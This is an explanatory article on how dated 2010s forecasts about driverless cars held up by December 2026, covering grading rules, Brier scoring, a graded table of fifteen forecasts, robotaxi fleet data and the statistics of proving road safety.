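# How 2010s predictions about driverless cars, 3D printing and personalized medicine held up

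## How can a prediction about technology be graded fairly?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and methods will be able to do, and by when. Between 2010 and the start of 2018, carmakers, market analysts, futurists and government officials published many forecasts about driverless cars, 3D printing and personalized medicine. These forecasts often gave a year, and most of those years had passed by December 2026. A driverless car, or autonomous vehicle, makes a whole trip with no person in it responsible for the driving. 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, makes an object by adding material layer by layer from a digital model. Personalized medicine, or precision medicine, means choosing prevention or treatment based on a patient's genes or other biological measurements.

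Grading a forecast requires knowing what the forecaster claimed as well as what happened. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten or more years and concluded that he could learn little from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In one example from 1983, a forecaster wrote that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000. This can't be graded without knowing what size counts as "large" and how many farms count as "significant".

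Ordinary words cause the same trouble. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, will "expand" to London. Waymo could issue a press release, get a testing permit and carry its first paying passenger months apart, and each could count as expansion.

### What counts as a forecast

To be graded, a forecast must be a public claim about the future with a named source, a publication date, a deadline and a checkable outcome. Carie Mullins of The Tauri Group, who reviewed old technology forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012, warned against forecasts without dates, metrics or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). If a forecaster named only a year, the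 deadline is the last day of that year, which gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

Claims that something "may" or "could" happen earn no credit, even when it does happen, because no outcome can contradict them. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example that he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. Phrases that imply a rough probability are less bad, but people interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had odds of about 65% in mind, but when he asked his colleagues what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recounted in the Wall Street Journal (2015).

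Every forecast gets one of six grades:

- **Met**: the event happened by the deadline.
- **Met late**: it happened after the deadline but by December 2026.
- **Partly met**: a substantial part of the claim came true and another part did not.
- **Missed**: the deadline passed and the event had still not happened by December 2026.
- **Not yet due**: the deadline lies after December 2026.
- **Too vague to grade**: reasonable readers of the wording could reach different verdicts.

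Muehlhauser's exception applies to the last grade. If every sensible reading of a loose claim leads to the same verdict, the claim gets that verdict. Each grade also applies only as of a given date, so a forecast that counts as missed in December 2026 could become "met late" a year later.

Some forecasters gave a date before which something would *not* happen. Such a forecast is correct if the event hasn't happened by that date, even if it never happens. This is a safer kind of claim, since it is wrong only if the event happens before the date.

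A prediction should be graded on its original wording, because retelling can make it sound more certain. In a survey published by the World Economic Forum in 2015, the average date by which respondents expected the first implantable mobile phone to be on sale was 2023. TechRepublic's *The 21 technology tipping points that will transform our world* stated as fact that such a phone would be on sale by 2023. Tuck School of Business' *6 amazing technologies and when you can expect them* did much the same with the survey's date for 3D-printed consumer goods. Grading these retellings would hold the respondents to a certainty they never expressed.

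Grading a prediction by its original wording works only if the words had a settled meaning, and in 2010 "driverless" had none. Engineers now use the scale in SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in January 2014. At levels 0 to 2 a person drives, with varying amounts of help. *Driving Automation Definitions* counts anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, but it drives only within limits, such as one city district. Level 5 removes those limits. Driverless cars are at level 4 or 5. Remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car when its system is uncertain (by confirming, say, that the object ahead is an empty bag), does not lower the level, but steering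 the car remotely in real time does not count as automation.

### Which forecasts to grade

A set of forecasts drawn from magazine round-ups of famous failures would consist mostly of misses, however good forecasters really were. Magazines print these round-ups whenever a decade ends, and ITPro's *2020 vision*, with its 3D printer in every home and its drones dropping parcels in the back garden, is typical. Choosing famous futurists can bias the sample the other way, since some are famous because they happened to be right. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, had researchers grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein partly because their fame did not depend on their predictions coming true. The software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists for the same reason. Every one of them had a poor record, so he added better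 forecasters from memory for contrast and admitted that this introduced bias.

The best protection against selective grading is a complete list of predictions published before anyone knew the outcomes, because the embarrassing, dull and correct ones all count. The forecasts examined here date from January 2010 to 1 January 2018 and rely on such lists. The period ends on the day the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (2018), which makes dozens of dated claims about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight. The Forum's survey is another such list.

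Lists do not remove the problem entirely, because the people who write them choose the items. Brooks chose his already believing that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a first demonstration. Carmakers announced their plans one at a time, so their promises have to be collected from press releases and news reports, which probably over-represent the spectacular misses. Counting the failures among those promises therefore doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

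A separate worry is that some forecasters grade their own predictions. When Open Philanthropy published the accuracy of its staff's forecasts, it cautioned that the person who made a prediction was usually the person who scored it. Brooks also grades his own list, though he does so publicly. In 2018 he wrote that fifty of the hundred biggest US cities would have driverless taxis no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explained that he had meant cars with no human help at all, but would now also count services in which a remote operator can intervene. This change made his forecast easier to refute, but he still marked it correct, about eighteen months early. The forecast may well prove correct, but under the six grades it is not yet due.

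### What to record about each forecast

The World Economic Forum's survey shows why a grade alone is not enough. In March 2015, the Forum's council on the future of software asked executives and experts from the information and communications industry when they expected 21 "tipping points", or moments when a technology reaches the mainstream. Respondents picked a range of years, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". *Deep Shift* (2015) reports two figures for each tipping point, based on 816 responses: the average expected year and the share of respondents who expected it by 2025.

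The average years leave out everyone who answered "never". This hardly matters for driverless cars, since only 1% did so, but it matters a lot for an artificial intelligence sitting on a company's board of directors, where 30.5% said never and the published average is still 2026. The council considered giving "never" an arbitrary value, such as 50 years, but judged that less sound. The average year can also differ from the deadline suggested by the share of respondents who expected a change by 2025. For example, 78.2% expected driverless cars to equal 10% of all cars on US roads by 2025, yet the average year was 2026 because a minority gave very late dates.

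Each forecast is recorded with four details, one of which is the reason behind it. An anecdote-based forecast rests mainly on a demonstration, a prototype or a single success. A trend-based forecast extends a measured series, such as sales or cost. A mechanism-based forecast states the steps, costs or limits that would produce or prevent the outcome. The Forum's survey recorded no reasons from its respondents, but the council supplied some. It accompanied the printed liver forecast with the story of a boy in Beijing who had a printed vertebra, which is an anecdote, and the printed consumer goods forecast with the 68% growth in printer shipments in 2014, which is a trend.

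A fair grade also takes into account the speaker's financial stake, which does not make a forecast wrong but does give the speaker a reason to sound confident. The council's chair ran BSA, the software industry's trade association, and the council's members included the chief economist of General Electric. *Deep Shift* presents General Electric's 3D-printed fuel nozzle as an example of progress.

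Claims also come in two kinds. A first-instance claim is that something will happen at least once, such as the first transplant of a printed liver. A share claim is that something will reach a given portion of a market or stock, such as 10% of all cars on the road. A single hospital or workshop can make a first-instance claim come true, but a share claim needs factories, buyers and years of replacing what is already in use.

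The last detail is the number of years the forecaster allowed. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. That is a good reason to write down the reasoning and the years allowed. There is less support for including the stake and the kind of claim, which are on the list because they could plausibly matter.

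The years allowed also yield a measure of how late an event was, the delay ratio:

$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{years from publication to the event}}{\text{years from publication to the deadline}}$$

If a company said at the start of 2012 that a product would be on sale within five years, and it appeared at the start of 2020, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 8/5, or 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too early. If the event has not happened yet, the ratio is only a minimum. A March 2015 survey item with a 2025 deadline that was still outstanding in December 2026 has a ratio of at least 1.09, since the forecast allowed almost eleven years and not quite twelve had passed. If someone in March 2015 had allowed two years for the same event, the minimum would be 5.9. A low minimum may only mean that the deadline was recent, so it doesn't show that the forecast was nearly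 right.

### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a flat "will", and for them the usual measure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could raise their marks under older schemes by hedging rather than by saying what they expected. For events that either happen or do not, University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the simple form:

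$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{(f_1 - o_1)^2 + (f_2 - o_2)^2 + \dots + (f_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the stated probability of event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect record scores 0. A forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, because every gap between forecast and outcome is 0.5, which squares to 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

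The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters no incentive to exaggerate or hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but announces $q$. The expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which simplifies to $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when $q = p$.

The second term, $p(1-p)$, measures how hard the events are to predict. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster with no skill who says 30% every morning scores 0.21. If it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster with no skill who says 10% every morning scores 0.09. For this reason NOAA, the US weather agency, warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples of events.

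### A worked example

Four items in the Forum's survey concern driverless cars or 3D printing. Treating the share of respondents who expected each event by 2025 as if it were a probability gives these squared gaps:

| Event by 2025 | Kind of claim | Share expecting it | Gap squared if it did not happen | Gap squared if it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars equal 10% of cars on US roads | share | 78.2% | 0.612 | 0.048 |
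| First 3D-printed car in production | first-instance | 84.1% | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | share | 81.1% | 0.658 | 0.036 |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | first-instance | 76.4% | 0.584 | 0.056 |

If none of the four predictions came true, the Brier score is the average of the fourth column, 0.64. That is far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. If the printed car prediction counts as met, its entry falls from 0.707 to 0.025 and the score falls to 0.47.

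The scores of 0.64 and 0.47 depend on reading the Forum's table as a list of odds, but a share of respondents is not a probability. Each respondent chose a band of years and did not state how sure they were. If all 816 had thought a printed liver 60% likely by 2025, every one of them might have ticked a date within ten years. The share would then have been 100%, and the squared gap after a failure would have been 1 instead of 0.36. Four events are also very few. Tetlock and Gardner point out that nobody can call a single 75% forecast wrong just because the event didn't happen, and four forecasts from the same people in the same month are not much easier to judge.

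The drop from 0.64 to 0.47 comes from one grader's decision about the phrase "in production". Reasonable people could disagree about how much of the car must be printed and how many copies make a production run, so the honest course is to publish both scores. The choice of deadline matters much less in this case. Using the survey's average date of 2026 for driverless cars would exclude that item as not yet due, and the other three would average 0.65 if all missed. The survey scores worse than a coin toss even if the disputed car counts as a success. If both first-instance claims had come true, its score would still be worse, at 0.34.

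## How did the dated forecasts about driverless cars turn out?

By December 2026 driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities and several Chinese ones. Almost all were robotaxis, which people hire by the ride, usually inside a fixed area. Many forecasters of the 2010s had a different kind of car in mind. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that "self driving car" first suggested a family car that would take its owner wherever they told it to go. Judging the forecasts therefore means comparing them with a taxi fleet, and several of the grades depend on its size.

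### What was on the road in late 2026

Waymo ran by far the largest American service, though counts of its cities range from 13 to 15. Waymo counted 14 after launching in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave the same number. In mid-November, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas. A day later Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported 15 metro areas.

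Some of the gap comes from how people divide up the San Francisco Bay Area. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, mentions 13 metropolitan areas, lists 14 in his table and says the total is 15 if San José is counted separately. A later launch may explain the rest, since FutureSearch puts Waymo at 11 cities in April and 15 by late October. The grades below don't depend on which count is right.

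Fleet size is a better measure than the number of cities, because most of Waymo's cars are in a few places. In Herger's breakdown for September, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had about two thirds of the cars, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each. Waymo's recall filings in November covered 4,488 vehicles, up from 3,871 in June, according to FutureSearch. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report that the company was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant adding about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year.

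Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026 and has published no higher figure since. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that a spokesperson still put the number at more than half a million in November. FutureSearch thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, because the fleet's weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November.

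California publishes firmer numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. He also found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state were driven without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Any taxi drives empty to its next customer, but Hubbard suspects that Waymo also had more cars than it needed in a slow July and August, and that it was using some to prepare for new territory.

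On 11 November that year, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the only five markets that had them.

Tesla's service is harder to measure. In early September the company announced that its robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether these included miles with a supervisor in the car. The Cybercab, a two-door Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals, was running only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December. Tesla had 34 cars in Houston (Lambert 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi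 geofence expansion*). For one week in October Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo did, but Waymo drove seven times as many as Tesla nationally (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel. At the start of 2026 the company was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied, according to Brooks.

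The main Chinese operators are Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides in its busiest week of October 2025, the same weekly figure Waymo had announced that April. Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis by early 2026.

These driverless fleets are tiny next to the number of ordinary cars. Brooks calculated in 2018 that 0.01% of American cars would be about 26,000, which implies a total of 260 million. Waymo's 4,488 vehicles are 0.0017% of that total, or one car in 58,000. Doubling that share to allow for Tesla and Zoox would still leave it below 0.004%.

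### Fifteen forecasts

The forecasts below come from company announcements, talks, interviews and analysts' reports between September 2012 and November 2017. A delay ratio marked "at least" is a minimum as of 5 December 2026.

| Forecaster and occasion | Claim | Deadline | Grade | Delay ratio | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, at the signing of California's driverless-car law, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience the technology within five years | September 2017 | Met late | 1.6 | Anecdote: Google's test cars |
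| Nissan, press announcement, August 2013 | Several models with commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" | 2020 | Missed | at least 1.8 | Anecdote: a prototype |
| Volvo, press announcement, December 2013 | 100 self-driving cars in customers' hands on chosen roads around Gothenburg | 2017 | Missed | at least 3.2 | Mechanism: a limited set of roads, agreed with the authorities |
| IHS Automotive, analysts' report, January 2014 | 230,000 self-driving cars sold worldwide in 2025 | 2025 | Missed | at least 1.1 | Mechanism: falling cost of the equipment |
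| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, TED talk, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not get a driving licence at 16 | Autumn 2019 | Missed | none (tied to one date) | Anecdote: road tests |
| World Economic Forum survey, March 2015 | Driverless cars equal 10% of cars on US roads | 2025 | Missed | at least 1.1 | None recorded |
| BI Intelligence, Business Insider's research arm, 2015 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Partly met | 1 or less for the headline number | Trend: features already reaching new cars |
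| Baidu, announcement of its driving unit, December 2015 | Self-driving buses on the road in three years, mass production in five | 2018 and 2020 | Partly met | 0.9 for the first buses | Anecdote: a test drive in Beijing |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, interview with Fortune, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | Met late | about 5 | None, beyond saying that the pieces existed |
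| Elon Musk, Twitter, January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles can summon an empty Tesla from New York in about two years | January 2018 | Missed | at least 5.4 | Anecdote: a new feature for parking without a driver |
| Ford, press announcement, August 2016 | A high-volume level 4 car with no steering wheel, working in a ride service | 2021 | Missed | at least 1.9 | Mechanism: a limited area and bought-in sensors and maps |
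| John Zimmer of Lyft, essay, September 2016 | Driverless cars give most Lyft rides within five years | September 2021 | Missed | at least 2.0 | Mechanism: the cost of owning a car that sits idle |
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary, interview, 2016 | Driverless cars operate across the country, and families call one from home | 2021 | Met late | 1.9 | None stated |
| Honda, company briefing, June 2017 | Level 3 on highways by 2020, level 4 in private cars by about 2025 | 2020 and 2025 | Partly met | 1.05 for level 3, at least 1.1 for level 4 | Mechanism: highways first, then other roads |
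| General Motors, investor presentation, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Met late | 2.2 | Trend: test results and falling cost per mile |

None of the fifteen forecasts came fully true on time. Eight failed, four came true late and three came partly true. The list leans towards famous promises.

Honda came closest among the carmakers, mostly because the first half of its forecast was so modest. In March 2021, nine weeks after its deadline, it began leasing 100 Legend sedans in Japan whose drivers could take their eyes off the road in slow expressway traffic. That was a very small launch, and the cars were only level 3, not driverless. Honda also had no level 4 private car by the end of 2025, its target date.

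The BI Intelligence forecast was close to correct because of how it defined a self-driving car. Its headline predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, and people repeated this as a forecast about cars without drivers. But the report defined a self-driving car as one that can accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no involvement from the driver. By that definition the number was probably right, because adaptive cruise control and steering assistance had become common on new cars by 2020. The report also sensibly put truly driverless cars a long way off. It was wrong to expect that fully autonomous cars that a person could still choose to drive would reach buyers within about five years. Judged by its text rather than its headline, the forecast held up better than most of the others in the table.

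Whether Baidu met its forecast for buses also depends on what counts as mass production. In July 2018, five months before the three-year deadline, the company announced that its partner King Long had built the hundredth Apolong, a level 4 minibus. Baidu called this volume production, but most people would not call a hundred minibuses mass production, and these ran slowly on short routes, mostly in parks and other enclosed sites. "Partly met" seems fair, although a grader who took Baidu's words at face value would mark the forecast as met.

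The grade for Brin's forecast depends on which of three events counts as fulfilling it. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in a Google car on public streets in Austin, which would make Brin right with almost two years to spare. In April 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, but with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. The table uses the 2020 date because Brin spoke of ordinary people, and a ride by one invited passenger is a demonstration. Even with that date, his ratio of 1.6 is among the better results for forecasts of a public driverless service.

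The General Motors forecast shows a weakness in the grades, because "met late" reflects the start of the company's robotaxi service but not its end. Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, two and a half years late. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. GM suspended the service that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024, as Brooks recounts. A stricter grader could also mark the forecast as missed because a few hundred cars were never "at scale".

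Foxx's forecast gets the most generous grade in the table. At the end of 2021, a family could call a driverless car in part of the Phoenix area and almost nowhere else. By September 2026, families could do so in 14 cities from San Francisco to Tampa. That reasonably counts as "across the country", though someone who took the phrase to include small towns would call the forecast a miss.

### How far off were the forecasts of market share?

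The delay ratio doesn't show how large the error is in forecasts of driverless cars' share. The World Economic Forum's forecast has a ratio of only 1.1, but 10% of American cars is about 26 million vehicles, some 5,800 times Waymo's fleet.

Waymo's growth gives a better, though rough, estimate of the delay. Brooks cites estimates that add up to about 1,840 Waymo cars in August 2025. The fleet reached 4,488 in November 2026, so it was doubling about once a year. If it kept doubling annually, it would reach 26 million twelve and a half years later, in 2039, and the ratio would be about 2.2. Few fleets double thirteen times in a row, so the true ratio is likely to be higher, unless other companies add a great many cars or people start buying their own driverless cars.

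Zimmer's forecast that driverless cars would provide more than half of Lyft's rides by 2021 missed by a similar margin. Lyft reported about 249 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, or 19 million a week. Even if all of Waymo's half a million weekly rides had been Lyft rides, they would have made up less than 3% of that total.

IHS was more cautious than either, but it still expected 230,000 driverless cars to be sold worldwide in 2025. The American and Chinese robotaxi fleets together numbered in the thousands that year.

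### Was Rodney Brooks too strict with the executives?

Every January, Brooks updates a chart of twenty forecasts by car and technology executives, which he presents as a snapshot of the mood in 2017. In the 2026 edition, he wrote that eighteen had fallen due, some of them seven years earlier, and that none had come true by its date or since.

The second verdict depends on Brooks's definition. He does not count Waymo, Zoox or Cruise as what the executives promised, because all three have relied on remote staff whom a car can contact when it is stuck. They do qualify under the SAE standard, which allows remote advice.

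The evidence on how often the cars need remote help is mixed. Brooks wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. In the California data, Hubbard counted 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one for every 200 miles. That count may leave out advice that cars receive without stopping, but the two figures are far apart.

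A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports Brooks's view. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and some sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, agrees with Brooks on the wording. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua, because people behind the scenes still do so much.

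Eleven of the fifteen rows in the table are promises by companies or their executives about their own products. Under the SAE definition, Brin's promise, General Motors' promise and Musk's promise of complete autonomy came true late, and Baidu's and Honda's came true in part. Under Brooks's stricter definition, Brin's and General Motors' fail, and so does Musk's if Tesla's cars rely on remote staff as its rivals' cars do. Tesla's Austin fleet did not appear to be running without supervisors until August 2026, after Brooks wrote, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

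Brooks is therefore too strict when he says that nothing on such a list has happened yet, at least under the SAE definition. But he is right about the deadlines, because none of the eleven promises was kept in full by its date under either definition.

The choice of definition changes so few grades because most of these promises were about one company's cars. Ford described a level 4 vehicle with no steering wheel that would carry passengers in a ride service. Zoox and Tesla now run vehicles like that, but Ford does not, having closed its self-driving partner Argo AI in 2022. Ford's announcement was a good description of what the industry did several years later, but it failed as a promise to Ford's customers and shareholders.

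### How often has Elon Musk been right?

Musk has made more dated forecasts about driverless cars than anyone else in the table, and his have the worst delay ratios. Even if a fleet confined to parts of a few Texas cities counts as complete autonomy, it took about five times as long as he promised. His other forecast, that an owner could summon a car across the continent, is still unmet.

Two examples may not be representative, but there is a fuller count. For *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. collected every dated prediction by Musk they could find. They searched his Twitter posts for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", searched Google for news stories and interviews, and asked an AI research tool from OpenAI to find more without favouring hits or misses. They then checked each result by hand. They counted only predictions with a stated or clearly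 implied deadline that had passed, and left out trivial claims and anything Musk could easily bring about himself, such as an announcement on a given day.

Of the 43 predictions that remained, 7 came true on time, or 16%:

| Topic | Predictions | Came true on time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and cars | 17 | 2 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 |
| Society | 6 | 2 |
| Neuralink | 2 | 1 |
| Boring Company, COVID, Twitter, AI and other | 8 | 0 |

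In 2014, Musk was confident that within a year a Tesla would drive from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching any controls. In October 2018, Tesla released a feature that followed such a route, but drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel.

A 16% success rate is not damning by itself, because some things are hard to predict and an ambitious target can be worth setting. But in 2024 Musk wrote that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so half his predictions should come early and half late. If each of the 43 predictions had an independent 50% chance of success, the probability of 7 or fewer successes would be about 1 in 220,000. For the 17 about cars, the probability of 2 or fewer would be about 1 in 850.

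The predictions are not independent. A company that is late with self-driving software will miss several related dates for the same reason, so the real odds are less extreme than these. Musk described his method in 2024, and he may not have been using it in 2012 or 2014.

Correcting errors in the count is unlikely to bring his success rate up to 50%. Greenberg and his co-author admit that journalists may report his failures more eagerly than his successes, which would make the successes harder to find. But to reach 50%, the search would have to have missed 29 correct predictions and no wrong ones, and it found only 7 correct ones. Regrading alone would have to turn about 15 of the 36 failures into successes, and no successes into failures.

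## Why did driverless cars arrive later and in a different form than forecast?

Waymo launched publicly near Phoenix five years after Steve Mahan's ride through Austin. Engineers spent much of that time on situations that rarely come up in a demonstration ride. Other causes kept the fleets small after the launch. Even if the engineers had finished on time, the largest forecasts would have been wrong, because people replace ordinary cars slowly.

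### Why was a car that handled almost every mile not ready?

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose ten kinds of trouble each turn up once in 1,000 miles, a hundred kinds once in 100,000 miles, and a thousand kinds once in 10 million miles. A car that can't handle any of them runs into trouble about every 90 miles. Solving the ten common kinds raises that to about 900 miles. Solving the next hundred raises it to 10,000, but engineers must drive around 100,000 miles to meet each of those problems even once. For the remaining thousand, they must drive around 10 million.

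Nobody knows the real distribution, and one improvement to a learning system may help with many situations at once, so the true curve may be more favorable than this one. But on any curve of this general shape, a faultless demonstration of a few hundred miles comes very early in development.

Rare cases become frequent again as a fleet grows. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026. At that pace, something that happens once in a million miles happens about four times a week. An average American car covers about 11,500 miles a year, so its owner would meet the same event about once in 87 years.

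Three recalls in Waymo's sixth year of public service were of this kind. In the first, from December 2025, cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. In May 2026 Waymo recalled up to 3,791 cars after an empty one drove into floodwater in Texas, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). On faster roads, the software might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

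NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the third recall, which concerned freeway construction zones. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. In May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo traced these events partly to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. It updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. California's freeway ban followed less than five months later.

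### How many miles would prove that a driverless car is safe?

Even a company that had solved most of these problems would have struggled to prove it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

Let $r$ be the human death rate per mile. A car with the same rate gets through any one mile without a death with probability $1-r$, and through $n$ miles with probability $(1-r)^n$, which for a tiny $r$ is almost exactly $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human, the test must be so long that a car with rate $r$ would finish it without a death only 5% of the time:

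$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of ordinary drivers. Ordinary drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, and none about one time in twenty.

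Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than half of one per cent of the total.

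That is the easiest version of the test because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes far longer if the improvement is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars.

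By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of the 275 million. At the pace it reported in February, it would have passed that mark in early July. But Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, so outsiders can't simply apply the no-deaths formula. The company also considers its mileage too low to detect a difference in fatal crashes. The national death rate is only a rough comparison for a taxi fleet, because it also covers motorcycles, lorries and country roads.

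The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were down 82%. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on these streets, roughly twenty times the national death rate, so the same $3/r$ rule requires only about 14 million miles without such a crash.

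Waymo made these comparisons itself, though other researchers can check them against the crash reports it must file. One objection is that its cars often drive empty, with nobody on board to be hurt. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. A more serious limit is that the comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the cars that drove into freeway construction zones.

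The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of an earlier period in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

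American regulators never required 275 million miles of driving as proof of safety before a launch, and Waymo opened to the public long before it had driven that far. It relied on other evidence, including simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But only a working service could produce hundreds of millions of miles, and a cautious company would start that service with few cars. The difficulty of proving safety therefore explains the slow growth after 2020 better than it explains the late start.

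### Why did the product become a taxi and not a private car?

A level 4 car drives itself only within set limits, which suits a taxi company much better than a car buyer. The company chooses the streets, maps them in detail beforehand and turns down trips outside them. Someone who buys a car expects it to go anywhere, including other states, and no existing car can drive itself everywhere, which is what level 5 requires.

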